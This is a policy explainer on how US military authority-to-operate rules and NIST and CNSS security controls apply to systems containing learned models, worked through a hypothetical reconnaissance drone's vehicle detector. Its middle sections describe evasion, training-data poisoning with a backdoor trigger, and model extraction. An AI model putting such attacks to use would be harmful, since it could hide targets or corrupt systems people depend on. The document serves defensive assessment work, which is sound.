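# Authority to operate for military systems that use machine learning

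## Authority to operate, security controls and attacks on learned models

An authority to operate (ATO) is the signed decision that a US government information system may run. The senior government official who signs it, called the authorizing official, accepts the security risk that remains after engineers have protected the system and assessors have checked their work. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, requires a valid authorization for anything with digital capabilities before it begins operations. This includes weapons, control systems and stand-alone machines as well as office networks.

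Some of these systems now contain a learned model, a component whose behavior comes from training on examples. A hypothetical reconnaissance drone, for example, might carry a camera and a model that detects vehicles in the video. As with any military computer, the drone's software can have bugs and someone can eavesdrop on its radio link. But an adversary can also exploit what the model has learned without tampering with the computer, for instance by painting a truck so that the model no longer recognizes it. The procedure that leads to an ATO was developed around ordinary computer security problems, such as bugs and eavesdropping.

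### From the statute to the military instruction

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to run a comprehensive information security program based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. Agencies comply by following NIST's Risk Management Framework. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that under this framework agencies assess people, processes and technology together, as one system for one mission, rather than approving a technology in isolation. A program generally isn't covered by an approved software list or another program's ATO, though program managers and contractors often assume it is. The same software used in a different mission, with different users, currently needs its own ATO.

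The military version of the framework is DoD Instruction (DoDI) 8510.01. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), took effect on 19 July 2022. The instruction treats NIST's publications as the authoritative guidelines on the basis of Executive Order 13800. It takes its steps from NIST SP 800-37 and its security requirements from the catalogue NIST SP 800-53. It uses CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, for rating a system's impact levels and choosing the baseline, the starting set of requirements. Much of the working detail is on a departmental website, the RMF Knowledge Service.

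It has been reasonable to ask whether DoDI 8510.01 still governs since 24 September 2025, when a Department of War press release announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and referred to the Risk Management Framework as "previous". The construct has five phases and emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring. In the trade press, MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* went further and stated that the construct replaces the framework.

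A press release cannot cancel a departmental instruction, though. The department does that with another issuance. The first page of the 2022 text, for example, reissues and cancels the March 2014 version by name. The September announcement contains no such cancellation. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes the department's issuances, still listed DoDI 8510.01 under its 2022 title in October 2025, and a log of its publications from 24 September to 10 December 2025 includes no replacement. The instruction was also on the *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, in November 2025. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no successor through 3 August 2026. In July 2026 the chief information officer's policy page, the Department of War's *Library*, carried the instruction with a "DoW" label in place of "DoD".

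*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, keeps the ATO. In its passage on subscription software, authorizing officials issue and maintain one "in accordance with risk management processes". But the instruction omits DoDI 8510.01 from its references and directs readers to a "Cybersecurity Knowledge Service", although its portal for policy exceptions is still at the old RMF Knowledge Service address. The department seems to be avoiding the RMF name because it plans to retire it, and it may well reissue DoDI 8510.01. The omission does not cancel DoDI 8510.01, however, and on the public record the July 2022 version is the one legally in force in December 2026. Anyone about to submit documents under it should still check the official list of issuances that week.

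### What a control looks like

The procedure works through controls, the numbered security requirements in NIST SP 800-53. SI-7 is a typical one, on the integrity of software, firmware and information. (The letters stand for System and Information Integrity. They have nothing to do with the "SI", for "Super Intelligence", that US agencies have written in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

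SI-7 requires the organization to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to certain software, firmware and information, and to take certain actions when a tool finds such a change. The catalogue leaves blanks where the organization specifies what to check and what actions to take. The Department of Defense requires its components to fill these blanks with department-specific values from the Knowledge Service. A control can also have enhancements that add to it. For example, SI-7(1) calls for the check at particular moments, such as startup, or at a fixed interval.

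On the drone, the program office might meet SI-7 with a tool that computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each listed file at startup and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the model file is on the list, the tool will detect when someone has swapped it. A match shows that the file on board is the one the program approved, but not how the model behaves when the camera passes over a truck under an unusual tarpaulin.

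### The seven steps

DoDI 8510.01 divides the work into seven steps and assigns each task to named roles. The system owner or a program manager is responsible for the whole system. Common control providers run protections that many systems share, such as a guarded building or a login service. The control assessor checks the work.

| Step | What happens | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
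| Prepare | Leaders assign roles and set risk tolerance; the program identifies assets and assesses mission risk | Agency head, chief information officer and risk executives; then system owner and authorizing official | Risk management strategy, risk assessments, system registration |
| Categorize | The program describes the system and rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | System owner and information owner; authorizing official approves | System description and security categorization |
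| Select | The program chooses controls, tailors them and allocates them to parts of the system | System owner, common control providers, security architect; authorizing official approves | Security plan, monitoring strategy |
| Implement | Engineers put the controls in place | System owner, common control providers | Updated security plan |
| Assess | The assessor checks whether the controls work | Control assessor, whom the authorizing official selects; system owner corrects deficiencies | Assessment plan, security assessment report, plan of action and milestones |
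| Authorize | The official weighs the remaining risk and decides | Authorizing official, on documents from the system owner | Authorization decision document |
| Monitor | The program tracks changes, repeats assessments and reports; the official reviews the risk | System owner or program manager, control assessor, authorizing official | Status reports, updated authorization documents |

The Prepare step has eighteen tasks, more than any other step, though two are optional. The first seven concern the organization as a whole, and the other eleven concern the particular system. In one task that matters a great deal for the drone, the authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, which defines everything that one ATO covers. The official, or a designated representative, later approves the categorization, the security plan and the assessment plan. The official therefore has several chances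 to ask for something more, including a test of the model, before the finished documents arrive.

Select is the natural place to ask. The program begins from a baseline and tailors it, adding, dropping or adjusting controls for this particular system and documenting the reasons. Anything the program leaves out at this step will be hard to add later, because the instruction defines the assessor's job as determining whether the controls are correctly implemented, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. If no control in the drone's security plan concerns the model's behavior under attack, an assessor can do the job faultlessly and have nothing to report about that behavior.

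Under the instruction, the authorizing official could also learn from test results whether a model can be fooled. Assessment reports must include results from developer, engineering, developmental and operational test events, and components must send cybersecurity test results to the official. These could include results from a trial in which testers tried to fool the vehicle detector, but someone would first have to run the trial and regard it as a cybersecurity test.

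When the assessor finds deficiencies, the system owner corrects what can be corrected and enters the rest in a plan of action and milestones, which tracks who will fix each one and by when. The authorization package consists of this plan, the security plan, the security assessment report and the decision document. The Department of Defense calls these four documents the minimum that another organization needs to accept the system.

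The instruction requires authorizing officials to be government personnel, complete training for the role, and have relevant expertise in the technology the system uses. A designated representative may analyze the risk and propose a response, but only the authorizing official may make the decision. But Carroll finds that the assessment staff whose work the official relies on rarely combine deep knowledge of new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the framework, and describes the result as "compliance theater". The evidence for this is qualitative, mostly public documents and practitioners' accounts. Carroll also looked for baseline data on how long authorizations take, overall or by stage, and found none.

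The official can decide in four ways. DoDI 8510.01 names them and leaves the definitions to the Knowledge Service, but their ordinary meaning is settled enough:

- **Authority to operate.** The official finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the system may run.
- **Authority to operate with conditions.** The system may run as long as its owner meets stated terms. For the drone these might be a deadline for correcting a deficiency, or a ban on certain missions in the meantime.
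- **Interim authority to test.** The system may run for a limited time and only for testing. A unit cannot use it for real reconnaissance.
- **Denial.** The risk is too high. The system may not run, and if it is already running it has to stop.

Monitoring then continues until the system is disposed of. Components below the level of a system, such as a model on its own, don't need their own ATO and go through a shorter process that the department calls "Assess Only".

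### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

The usual vocabulary for attacks on learned models comes from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025). It covers attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Three of its attack classes matter most for a system like the drone.

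**Evasion** means changing what a finished model perceives so that it gives a wrong output. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, and f for the model, so that f(x) is the label the model gives. The attacker seeks a change d, from the set D of changes available to them, such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with d in D.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, rather than just any error, looks for a change d to the input x such that f(x + d) = t. The plus sign stands for any alteration of the input, whether in the digital file or in the physical scene. NIST (2025) gives a well-known example from image recognition, in which a model classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

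Most of the difficulty lies in D. Someone who has broken into the drone's video feed can alter every pixel, perhaps by amounts too small for a person to notice. The crew of a truck on the ground can use paint, netting, boards and mud, and whatever they do has to keep working as the drone's height, the light and the viewing angle change. The same model may resist one of these attackers and fail badly against the other, so a claim that a model is robust to evasion means little unless it specifies the changes the attacker could make. A detector's correct output also includes a box around the truck as well as a label, so the crew succeeds if no box appears.

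**Poisoning** happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data, the training process or the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its output. NIST defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying some of the training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, as when a supplier of model technology adds malicious code. Some poisoning makes the model useless, but a backdoor is harder to notice. For example, someone might add to the drone's training set a few hundred photographs of trucks with a small orange square on the roof, all labeled "no vehicle". The model may learn that the square means no vehicle. In that case, if s is the square, f(x) = y for ordinary pictures of trucks and f(x + s) = "no vehicle" for marked ones. An accuracy test on ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must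 alter both the training data and, later, the truck's roof, and NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs.

**Model extraction** is the theft of a model. NIST classes it as a privacy attack, in which someone interacts with a deployed model to extract information about it, such as its architecture or weights. With an image classifier, the attacker might submit many thousands of pictures, record the label returned for each, and train a second model on those pairs until it answers much as the first one does. If a drone crashes, whoever recovers it can also copy the weights from its storage. Under a strict reading of NIST's scope, this second case belongs to conventional security, because the attack is on the hardware. For a military system it makes more sense to use "model extraction" for both, because either way the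 adversary gets a copy on which to search for a working d, without having to test each candidate by driving a truck under a real drone.

NIST sorts all these attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. Its privacy category includes what security engineers would call the confidentiality of the model. A system owner uses nearly the same terms to categorize a system in the second step. Hiding a truck from the model causes a loss of integrity, and copying the model causes a loss of confidentiality, so the procedure's existing terms can cover these attacks.

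### Why a learned weakness is not a software flaw

An engineer would respond differently to each. Suppose the program that decodes the drone's video fails to check the length of an incoming message, so that an overlong message lets an attacker run commands. This error is in a specific place in the code. Whoever finds it reports it, it typically receives a number in a public list of vulnerabilities, and scanners then look for the affected version on every machine. The supplier changes a few lines, the program office installs the patch, and an assessor can confirm that the flaw is gone.

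Suppose that a certain pattern of netting hides trucks from the detector. The weakness lies in behavior that the model learned, which is spread across so many weights that no engineer can point to a faulty one. The software runs as its programmers intended, so even a perfect scan of the drone's computer would find nothing. The weakness usually has no vulnerability number either, even though NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on this family of attacks between 2021 and July 2024. A vulnerability number refers to a flaw in a product and version that many organizations run, and a detector that one military program trained on its own images may exist nowhere else.

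The program cannot patch the model as it would ordinary software. Retraining the model with pictures of the netting may well help against that netting, but it also changes the model's behavior elsewhere and gives no assurance against the next pattern. NIST contrasts this with modern cryptography, parts of which rest on formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and some theoretical results show limits on how well common defenses can work. Most defenses are used because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

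Weaknesses in a learned model do not fit easily into a plan of action and milestones, where each entry needs a correction and a date. A detector that misses some trucks under some kinds of netting has a failure rate, rather than a flaw that is either present or absent as in ordinary software, and the rate depends on which changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make. An official can accept such a risk, or limit the missions on which it matters, but only after someone has measured it.

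Ordinary security still matters. NIST observes that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, and that the damage may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model. Controls on the infrastructure layer, meaning the hardware, operating system and software that host the model, help protect against poisoning and extraction. An intruder who cannot reach the training data cannot poison it from inside, and encrypted storage makes it harder to extract a model from a crashed drone. These controls do very little against someone who paints a truck to fool the model, because that attacker never touches the computer.

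A control may address a learned weakness to different degrees. It may only protect access, by keeping attackers away from the model and its data; it may allow testing, if a willing assessor could read it to include a test of the model; or it may require testing. The tasks that DoDI 8510.01 lists for its seven steps contain no reference to machine learning or AI, although the department has had a separate guide to tailoring controls for AI since July 2025. Another provision of the instruction might still bring the model into the assessment. When a program sets requirements and plans tests, it must rate the system's risk by the most severe threat to any single component, and a vehicle detector is a component. How the people in the table above apply the controls determines whether, when an authorizing official signs for the drone, anyone has examined how its model stands up to evasion, poisoning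 and extraction, or only the software and network that host it.

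## What receives the authorization and what is only assessed

When a system contains a learned model, the Department of Defense (DoD) authorizes the equipment and software that host the model and only assesses the model itself. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which adapts the Risk Management Framework to AI, sets out this arrangement. For a reconnaissance drone with a vehicle detector, the arrangement determines who signs the authorization that covers the detector and what that person should know about the detector before signing.

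### How far the Tailoring Guide binds

In 2024 David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network about a new overlay for AI. An overlay is a published set of additions and changes to a baseline for one kind of technology. The AI overlay covered training data, inputs, outputs and the models themselves. McKeown admitted that it was "a little bit more vague about what to look for" than other overlays, but called it a start. It was very probably the Tailoring Guide, whose first version is dated 2 July 2024. Version 2 followed on 14 July 2025. Most of its changes were minor, but it added lists of controls to consider when assessing a model.

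DoD describes the guide's content as tailoring guidance and best practices, and lets each military service or agency decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. But a program may not use tailoring to skip steps of the framework. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though their owners should use it in their annual control reviews.

Some of the guide is binding anyway, because it repeats policy from elsewhere, including the Assess Only requirement in DoDI 8510.01. The drone's program office can therefore reject a control on the guide's list and explain why, but it can't skip the assessment of the detector.

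The guide also predates the new construct, which Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) described two months later, and it assumes the old framework throughout. The chief information officer's policy page still listed the guide in July 2026, and the Department of War's software instruction, which took effect in September 2026, relies on it. Under that instruction, organizations may use AI tools to develop the department's proprietary software only if the tools' developers followed the "AI cybersecurity requirements" in the guide, although the guide presents its own control lists as optional. Those lists remain advice for the drone's detector, because it isn't a software development tool.

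### An authorized host and an assessed model

DoD's central rule is that "AI models do not need an ATO, but the actual system infrastructure layer does." An authorization covers a system with a boundary, and the model is one component inside it. Before a computer loads it, a trained detector is a file of numbers with no users, network connections or operating system, so many of the controls in NIST SP 800-53 would not apply to it.

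The official who authorizes the host accepts the risk of everything inside the authorization boundary, including any risk from the model.

The model itself goes through a version of Assess Only called "Assess and Incorporate". The program identifies the security requirements that apply to the model, tailors them, and has someone assess the model against them before use. Meanwhile, the host goes through the seven steps of the framework. The guide advises developers to agree in advance with the authorizing official on what must be shown at each checkpoint before the model can move on. When development ends, the evidence about the model goes into the host's authorization package, along with a recommendation on how to categorize the model. The control assessor reviews the combined package, and the authorizing official decides.

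The guide mentions the evidence in several places. Put together, and applied to the drone, it comes to this:

| Evidence | What it would contain for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Acquisition source | The contractor that supplied the detector, and the origin of any existing model it started from |
| Training background | Where the images came from, who labeled them, and how the contractor trained the model |
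| Scan results | Findings from tools that search the model's files and code for known vulnerabilities |
| Test results | Results of cybersecurity tests and of tests of the model itself |
| Software bill of materials | A list of the software components, such as code libraries, that come with the model |
| Change and acquisition records | Version history, approvals of changes, contract documents |

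A software bill of materials lists only software, so it can be complete and accurate even when the training set contains poisoned images. The training background is more relevant to poisoning, but the supplier provides most of that description. Only the test results could show how the detector behaves when someone is trying to fool it.

The bill of materials has a stronger basis in policy than the other items. The guide calls for one "when applicable", but the Department of War now requires one for all software developed, acquired or operated on its behalf. The department also requires evidence of a program's secure software practices as an input to risk management, including Assess Only. This rule clearly covers the code that runs the detector. Whether it covers a file of weights is less clear, because the instruction's definition of software gives firmware, operating systems, applications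 and cloud services as examples.

A program also has to decide which files count as "the model". DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, but the drone doesn't carry the training algorithm or data. It carries the weights they produced and some code that resizes each video frame before the weights are applied. If the model team and the host team each think that code belongs to the other, nobody may assess it. Listing the exact files and versions in the package would prevent this.

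DoD acknowledges that no single standard yet exists for how much of this evidence is enough. Two programs could follow the guide in good faith and submit very different packages, one backed by months of testing and the other by little more than a clean scan and a supplier's description.

### Servers, clouds, weapons and edge devices

The guide covers several kinds of host, and the process differs between them mainly in how the host gets its approval. The model always completes Assess Only, and its evidence always goes into a host's package.

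A server on the organization's own premises goes through the usual seven steps. If the drone program kept a copy of the detector on such a server to search old recordings, the server would need an authority to operate, and the evidence about the detector would go into the server's package.

For a cloud service, the system owner also has to follow the department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. In a hybrid cloud, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared computing, may already have issued the service a provisional authorization that the program's own official can build on. That authorization applies to the cloud service, so it can't cover a detector that the program uploads afterwards.

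Weapon systems, a category that includes autonomous vehicles, also follow the seven steps. The guide refers their owners to a set of security requirements for control systems and to the department's separate directive on autonomy in weapons. A model in a weapon system does not get its own authorization, even though a wrong output could contribute to an attack on the wrong target.

An edge device is a computer that processes data close to where sensors collect it. If the device is only a component approved through Assess Only, the model's evidence goes into the same package as the device's evidence. If the device has its own package as a system, the model's evidence goes into that package.

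The drone fits more than one of these cases. An uncrewed aircraft nearly fits the category of weapons and autonomous vehicles, and its onboard computer is an edge device. The simplest solution is to authorize the aircraft and its ground station as one system, with the onboard computer as a component, so that one package contains everything about the detector. The example assumes the program has done this.

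### The drone and its boundary

The drone and its numbers are invented. Its vehicle detector runs on an onboard computer. The drone radios the video, with a box around each detected vehicle, to a ground station, where an operator watches it. On clean test images, in which nobody has tried to hide or disguise anything, the detector finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles.

DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing systems that use AI, defines recall as the share of actual positive cases that a model identifies. A recall of 0.90 means that the model identified 90% of those cases. Recall does not include false alarms, such as a shed that the model wrongly marks as a positive case.

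The authorizing official now has to draw the boundary. NIST's *system boundary* defines it as excluding any connected system that has its own authorization. A playbook from the software company Rise8 adds practical criteria, including whether the parts support the same mission, have similar security requirements and handle similar information. By these criteria, the aircraft and the ground station belong within the same boundary, even when they are many kilometers apart.

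The boundary includes the camera, the onboard computer with its operating system and video software, the detector, the flight controls, both ends of the radio link, and the ground station with its operator accounts. The intelligence network that receives the unit's reports is outside the boundary because it has its own authorization. The program needs an agreement with that network's owner about what passes between the two systems, and control CA-3, on information exchange, applies to the connection.

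The computers on which the contractor trained the detector are also outside the drone's authorization. Under the guide, they need their own authorization as a development environment. An attacker could poison the detector by tampering with the training images on those computers long before the drone's own controls exist. The drone's authorization package includes information about that period only in its evidence about the detector.

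The scene that the camera views is also outside the boundary. A truck on the road below is neither a component of the drone nor a separately authorized system whose owner could sign an agreement, yet the detector classifies an image of it. An attacker who wants to alter that image between the camera and the detector must first get past the controls inside the boundary. The truck's crew can avoid those controls by using netting or paint to change how the truck looks before the camera captures it.

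The attack is still the official's concern. A program must consider threats from outside its system's boundary, where most attackers start, even though it can install protection only inside. DoD names evasion as a threat in the guide. The program can't put a control on the enemy's truck, so it can only make the detector harder to fool or change how people use its output.

### What a model can inherit from its host

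Inheritance lets a control count as met for one part of a system when something else already meets it. For example, an office network in a guarded building inherits the protection the guards provide. According to DoD, a model can sometimes inherit controls from the infrastructure layer, and the security team and the developers should establish exactly which ones.

The drone's detector can inherit many protections from the systems that host it. It has no login of its own, but the onboard computer and the ground station restrict who can reach it. If the drone encrypts its storage, that protects the model's weights too. The host's logs can record who replaced the model file and when. An assessor can test these protections once, on the host, and the model's documents can refer to the results. The model is also exposed to the host's weaknesses, so the guide calls for developers to see the vulnerabilities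 that assessors have found there.

DoD names controls against which someone should assess the algorithms and data directly, including integrity checks (SI-7), code review (SA-11(1)) and protection of the supply chain (SR-8). It does not list the controls a model cannot inherit. Training data, for example, needs direct assessment because nothing on the drone can establish where the contractor got its images or whether the people who labeled them were honest.

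When a program allocates controls under DoDI 8510.01, it designates each one as common, system-specific or hybrid. SI-7, the integrity control, would sensibly be hybrid for the detector, because the onboard computer supplies the fingerprinting tool but the correct fingerprint has to come from the people who trained and tested the model. If they approve a model that contains a backdoor, the onboard computer will protect that version from changes.

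The detector can't inherit resistance to evasion either, because no other part of the drone has it. A security plan can unintentionally obscure this by marking most of the model's controls as inherited, which makes the model look well covered. An assessor may find it more useful to set those entries aside and look at the controls that remain.

A model also loses the protections it inherits from its host when it moves to a different one. A detector on a server in a locked room is protected by the lock, but a copy of the same file on an aircraft that may come down in enemy territory is not. The program can reuse evidence about how the model was trained, but it has to determine again for each host which protections the model inherits.

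### Who answers for performance

"Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance," according to a DoD guide, though it adds that performance figures should inform their decisions about risk. The guide leaves performance expectations to the organizations that use the models and to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance from the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer. The toolkit's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* is voluntary.

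Other documents impose firmer duties on other people. The testing manual requires program managers to give testers access to training data and model specifications, and operational test agencies to evaluate whether the system is effective in realistic conditions. The Department of War also requires its organizations to set measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability" and to verify them before deployment. That rule appears in a passage about AI in software development, so a program office might argue that it does not apply to a vehicle detector.

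There are good reasons for the authorizing official not to judge performance. Under DoDI 8510.01, the framework informs developmental and operational testing but does not replace it, and a separate instruction covers tests of whether a system functions. Whether a detector that finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles is good enough depends on the mission. That rate may be enough if the boxes it draws only help an operator who watches all the video anyway, but far too low if a commander will treat a road without boxes as empty. The people who set the requirement and the testers who measure against it are better placed to judge this than an official whose specialty is security risk. If that official judged it too, a program could receive conflicting verdicts on the same question.

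An attack can reduce performance, which makes it hard to separate the testers' work from the security engineers'. No adversary was involved when the detector missed the 100 vehicles on clean images, so those are ordinary errors for the testers to assess. But when a crew covers its truck with netting and the detector misses it, a tester can correctly call the result lower recall, and a security engineer can correctly call it a loss of integrity caused by an adversary.

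The clean figure says little about how large the loss could be. Let R be recall on clean images, and let R_D be the share of vehicles that the detector still finds whatever change from the set D their crews choose to make. Leaving the vehicle as it is counts as one of the choices in D, so

0 ≤ R_D ≤ R = 0.90.

The test on clean images sets only an upper limit on the detector's performance. A detector that no available netting can fool and one that cheap netting fools every time could both score 900 out of 1,000. An official who receives only that score can follow the guide by taking performance into account and still not know how easily the detector can be evaded.

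The governing instruction has the official decide whether the risk to operations, assets and individuals is acceptable, and that risk includes harm to a patrol that drives into vehicles the drone failed to report. The instruction's glossary, however, defines cybersecurity risk in terms of harm from "a cyber-attack or breach within an organization's network". An official who read this definition literally could send the whole problem back to the testers, because putting netting on a truck does not breach a network. The official's broader responsibility counts against that reading, as does the Tailoring Guide, which lists evasion among its threats.

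The DoD manual requires live fire testing, which examines a system's survivability and lethality under realistic conditions, to cover evasion and data poisoning attacks. This testing runs alongside the authorization process and informs different decisions. The risk is that the security assessor assumes the testers have dealt with evasion, while the testers assume the security assessor is handling anything that involves an adversary and a computer.

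Dividing responsibility by the cause of the missed detections would be more workable. The testers would answer for the 100 vehicles that the detector misses when nobody interferes. The authorizing official would have to know how many of the 900 it finds an enemy could hide, or accept in writing that nobody has measured this, but would not have to decide whether 900 is enough.

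## Setting impact levels and choosing controls

A program draws up its list of controls in the Categorize and Select steps, long before the authorizing official signs. That list largely determines whether the official ever sees a figure for how many vehicles an enemy could hide. The rules are in CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022). CNSS wrote the instruction for national security systems, but a Department of Defense memorandum of 16 October 2023, which DoD cites in the Tailoring Guide, applies its controls to all of the department's systems. A program office therefore can't avoid them by arguing that its drone is not a national security system.

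### Three ratings for one system

Federal law sets three security objectives for information. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see it, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. FIPS 199, a NIST standard, defines the impact of losing any of these as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

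The program starts with the types of information that the system handles, rather than with its hardware. The owner of each type rates it three times, once for each objective. CNSS notes that these owners may work outside the organization that runs the system. For each objective, the system then takes the highest rating that any type of information received. If L(t, o) is the level for information type t and objective o, the system's level is

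L(o) = the maximum of L(t, o) over all types t.

Under FIPS 200, civilian agencies use the highest of the three results as a single level for the whole system. CNSS keeps the three results separate, so a system can be rated M-H-M (moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability). Separate levels match controls to systems more precisely and reduce the need for tailoring.

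The ratings below are as invented as the drone.

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video and vehicle boxes | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Flight commands | Low | High | Moderate |
| Mission plans | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Detector weights and settings | Moderate | High | Low |
| Maintenance records | Low | Low | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

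Integrity is high because a patrol may act on the vehicle boxes, and a false or missing box could get people killed. Availability is only moderate because the aircraft flies home by itself if it loses contact, and the unit has other ways to watch a road.

The row for the detector's weights is easy to forget. NIST's standard catalogue of information types doesn't cover specific military missions, so the program has to write its own entries, and few people think of a model file as information with an owner. Omitting the row would not change the drone's overall rating, because the video is also rated moderate for confidentiality and high for integrity. But the authorization file would not show that anyone had considered what an enemy could do with a stolen copy of the detector.

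CNSS forbids programs from changing a system's categorization just to get more or fewer controls. A program office can't lower the integrity rating to moderate to reduce its work, and if it wants a demanding test of its model, it must ask for one through tailoring. The rating can change if the system's use changes. DoD recommends that owners of AI systems review their systems' outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case a new kind of output calls for a different impact level.

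### From the ratings to a list

CNSSI 1253 contains twenty tables, one for each family of controls. Each table has nine columns for the baselines: low, moderate and high under each of the three objectives. A control belongs to the drone's baseline if CNSS has marked it under moderate confidentiality, high integrity or moderate availability. In symbols, with B(o, l) as the set of controls marked for objective o at level l,

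baseline = B(confidentiality, moderate) ∪ B(integrity, high) ∪ B(availability, moderate).

An "X" means the control comes from NIST's own baselines. A "+" means CNSS added it for national security systems, usually with a reason such as insider threats or well-resourced attackers who may already be inside the network. Some entries also fill in a value that NIST left blank. AC-11, for example, requires a device to lock itself after at most 30 minutes of inactivity.

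For the drone this comes to roughly 400 to 500 controls, counting enhancements. NIST's baseline for high-impact systems has 370, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* on the online lookup tool myctrl.tools, and CNSS adds many more. In the access control table from AC-1 to AC-18(1), 48 entries apply to a system rated M-H-M, and 12 of them are not in NIST's high baseline. If every control family grew at that rate, the total would be close to 500. It could be lower, because other families may grow less and the drone doesn't need the controls that apply only at high availability.

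In that same stretch of the table, going from moderate to high integrity adds four entries, none of which concerns how the detector classifies a truck. These entries, all sensible for a drone, limit the circumstances in which people may use accounts, stop encrypted traffic from bypassing inspection, restrict powerful commands sent over a network, and authenticate remote commands.

Tailoring can greatly change the number of controls. Dentino (2024), in *CECS Baseline Security Controls*, set out reduced lists for the control systems that Air Force civil engineers run on bases. A stand-alone system had 90 controls at the moderate level and 97 at the high level. A system connected to the engineers' network had 189 at the low level and 195 at the moderate level, so the connection affected the number far more than the rating did. Dentino aimed partly to remove administrative controls that did little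 to harden the systems. A drone program could defend similar cuts, but someone making them might also remove a test of the detector, because the test measures a weakness without hardening anything.

CNSS lets a program drop a control if the system doesn't face the risk that the control addresses, unless law or policy requires the control. Lack of money or skill is not a valid reason to drop one. A control that the program can't meet must stay in the security plan, with a justification, and also go into the plan of action and milestones. For example, the program can drop the 30-minute lock (AC-11) for the drone's onboard computer, which has no screen or keyboard. The ground station has both, but an operator may watch video for an hour without touching a key, and a screen that locks in mid-flight would be dangerous. Because someone else could use an unlocked station, the program needs a substitute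 for the lock, such as a guarded room.

A program can also add controls, and sometimes it must. The baselines assume a typical system that has many users, sits on a network and serves general purposes. If a system departs from these assumptions, CNSS requires the program to adjust the controls to compensate. An aircraft with a single-purpose learned detector differs greatly from an office network, so an official has good grounds to ask which controls the program added to account for the difference.

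The tables give little help with that question. They flag controls mapped to ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. The nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains ATT&CK and a similar catalogue for attacks on AI, called ATLAS, but the tables have no column for ATLAS. CNSS requires programs to apply any of its overlays that fit. The 2022 instruction names overlays for classified information, space platforms, privacy, intelligence and transfers between security domains, but none for AI.

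### Whether evasion is a loss of integrity

Suppose a crew covers its truck with netting, and the detector misses the truck when the drone flies over. Nobody has altered the video, the weights or the radio signal. 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, which includes ensuring that information is authentic. People can reasonably disagree about whether the netting caused a loss of integrity under this definition.

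On a narrow reading of integrity, the system's integrity did not fail. The camera took an accurate picture of a truck under netting, the onboard computer passed it unchanged to the detector, and the detector produced the output its weights determine. Armies hid trucks from aerial photographers long before vehicle detectors existed, and nobody called that a breach of the camera. The narrow reading also gives security staff a job they can do, because they can check whether a file has changed but have no general way to check whether a report about the world is true.

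A broad reading of integrity covers the report the system produces. If an adversary causes the system to miss a truck, the operator sees no box around it, just as if an intruder had deleted the box. NIST's taxonomy also treats evasion as a violation of integrity. DoD leans toward this reading when it warns that neglecting the integrity and confidentiality of AI systems can lead to biased outputs and misinformed choices. But that warning is mainly about protecting data, so it doesn't settle whether integrity is violated when the camera records the truck accurately and the system misses it.

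The drone's rating is the same on both readings because FIPS 199 bases it on how much harm a loss would do, regardless of how an adversary causes the loss. An information owner who considers only the intruder will still rate integrity as high, because a deleted box could send a patrol into an ambush.

The choice affects how the program later justifies its controls. On the narrow reading, the program can show that all its integrity controls work and leave the netting to the testers. On the broad reading, the risk assessment has to cover the netting as a threat to integrity, and the security plan has to explain why no control deals with it. The broad reading suits a system like this better, because the official's decision covers the risk to the patrol. A program could state in its categorization that a false or missing vehicle report counts as a loss of integrity whenever an adversary caused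 it. Once the official approved the categorization, the definition would be settled for that system.

### How to read a control

A control in NIST SP 800-53 has a short statement of the requirement, followed by a discussion that explains the control's purpose and gives examples but adds no requirements. A companion publication, NIST SP 800-53A, gives the procedure assessors use to decide whether a system meets the control.

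SC-28, the control on information at rest, requires the organization to protect the confidentiality or integrity, or both, of whatever stored information it specifies. According to the control's discussion, information is "at rest" when it is in storage rather than in use or in transit, and encryption is one way to protect it. Neither the requirement nor the discussion mentions model weights, so the drone program should include the weight file in the information it specifies.

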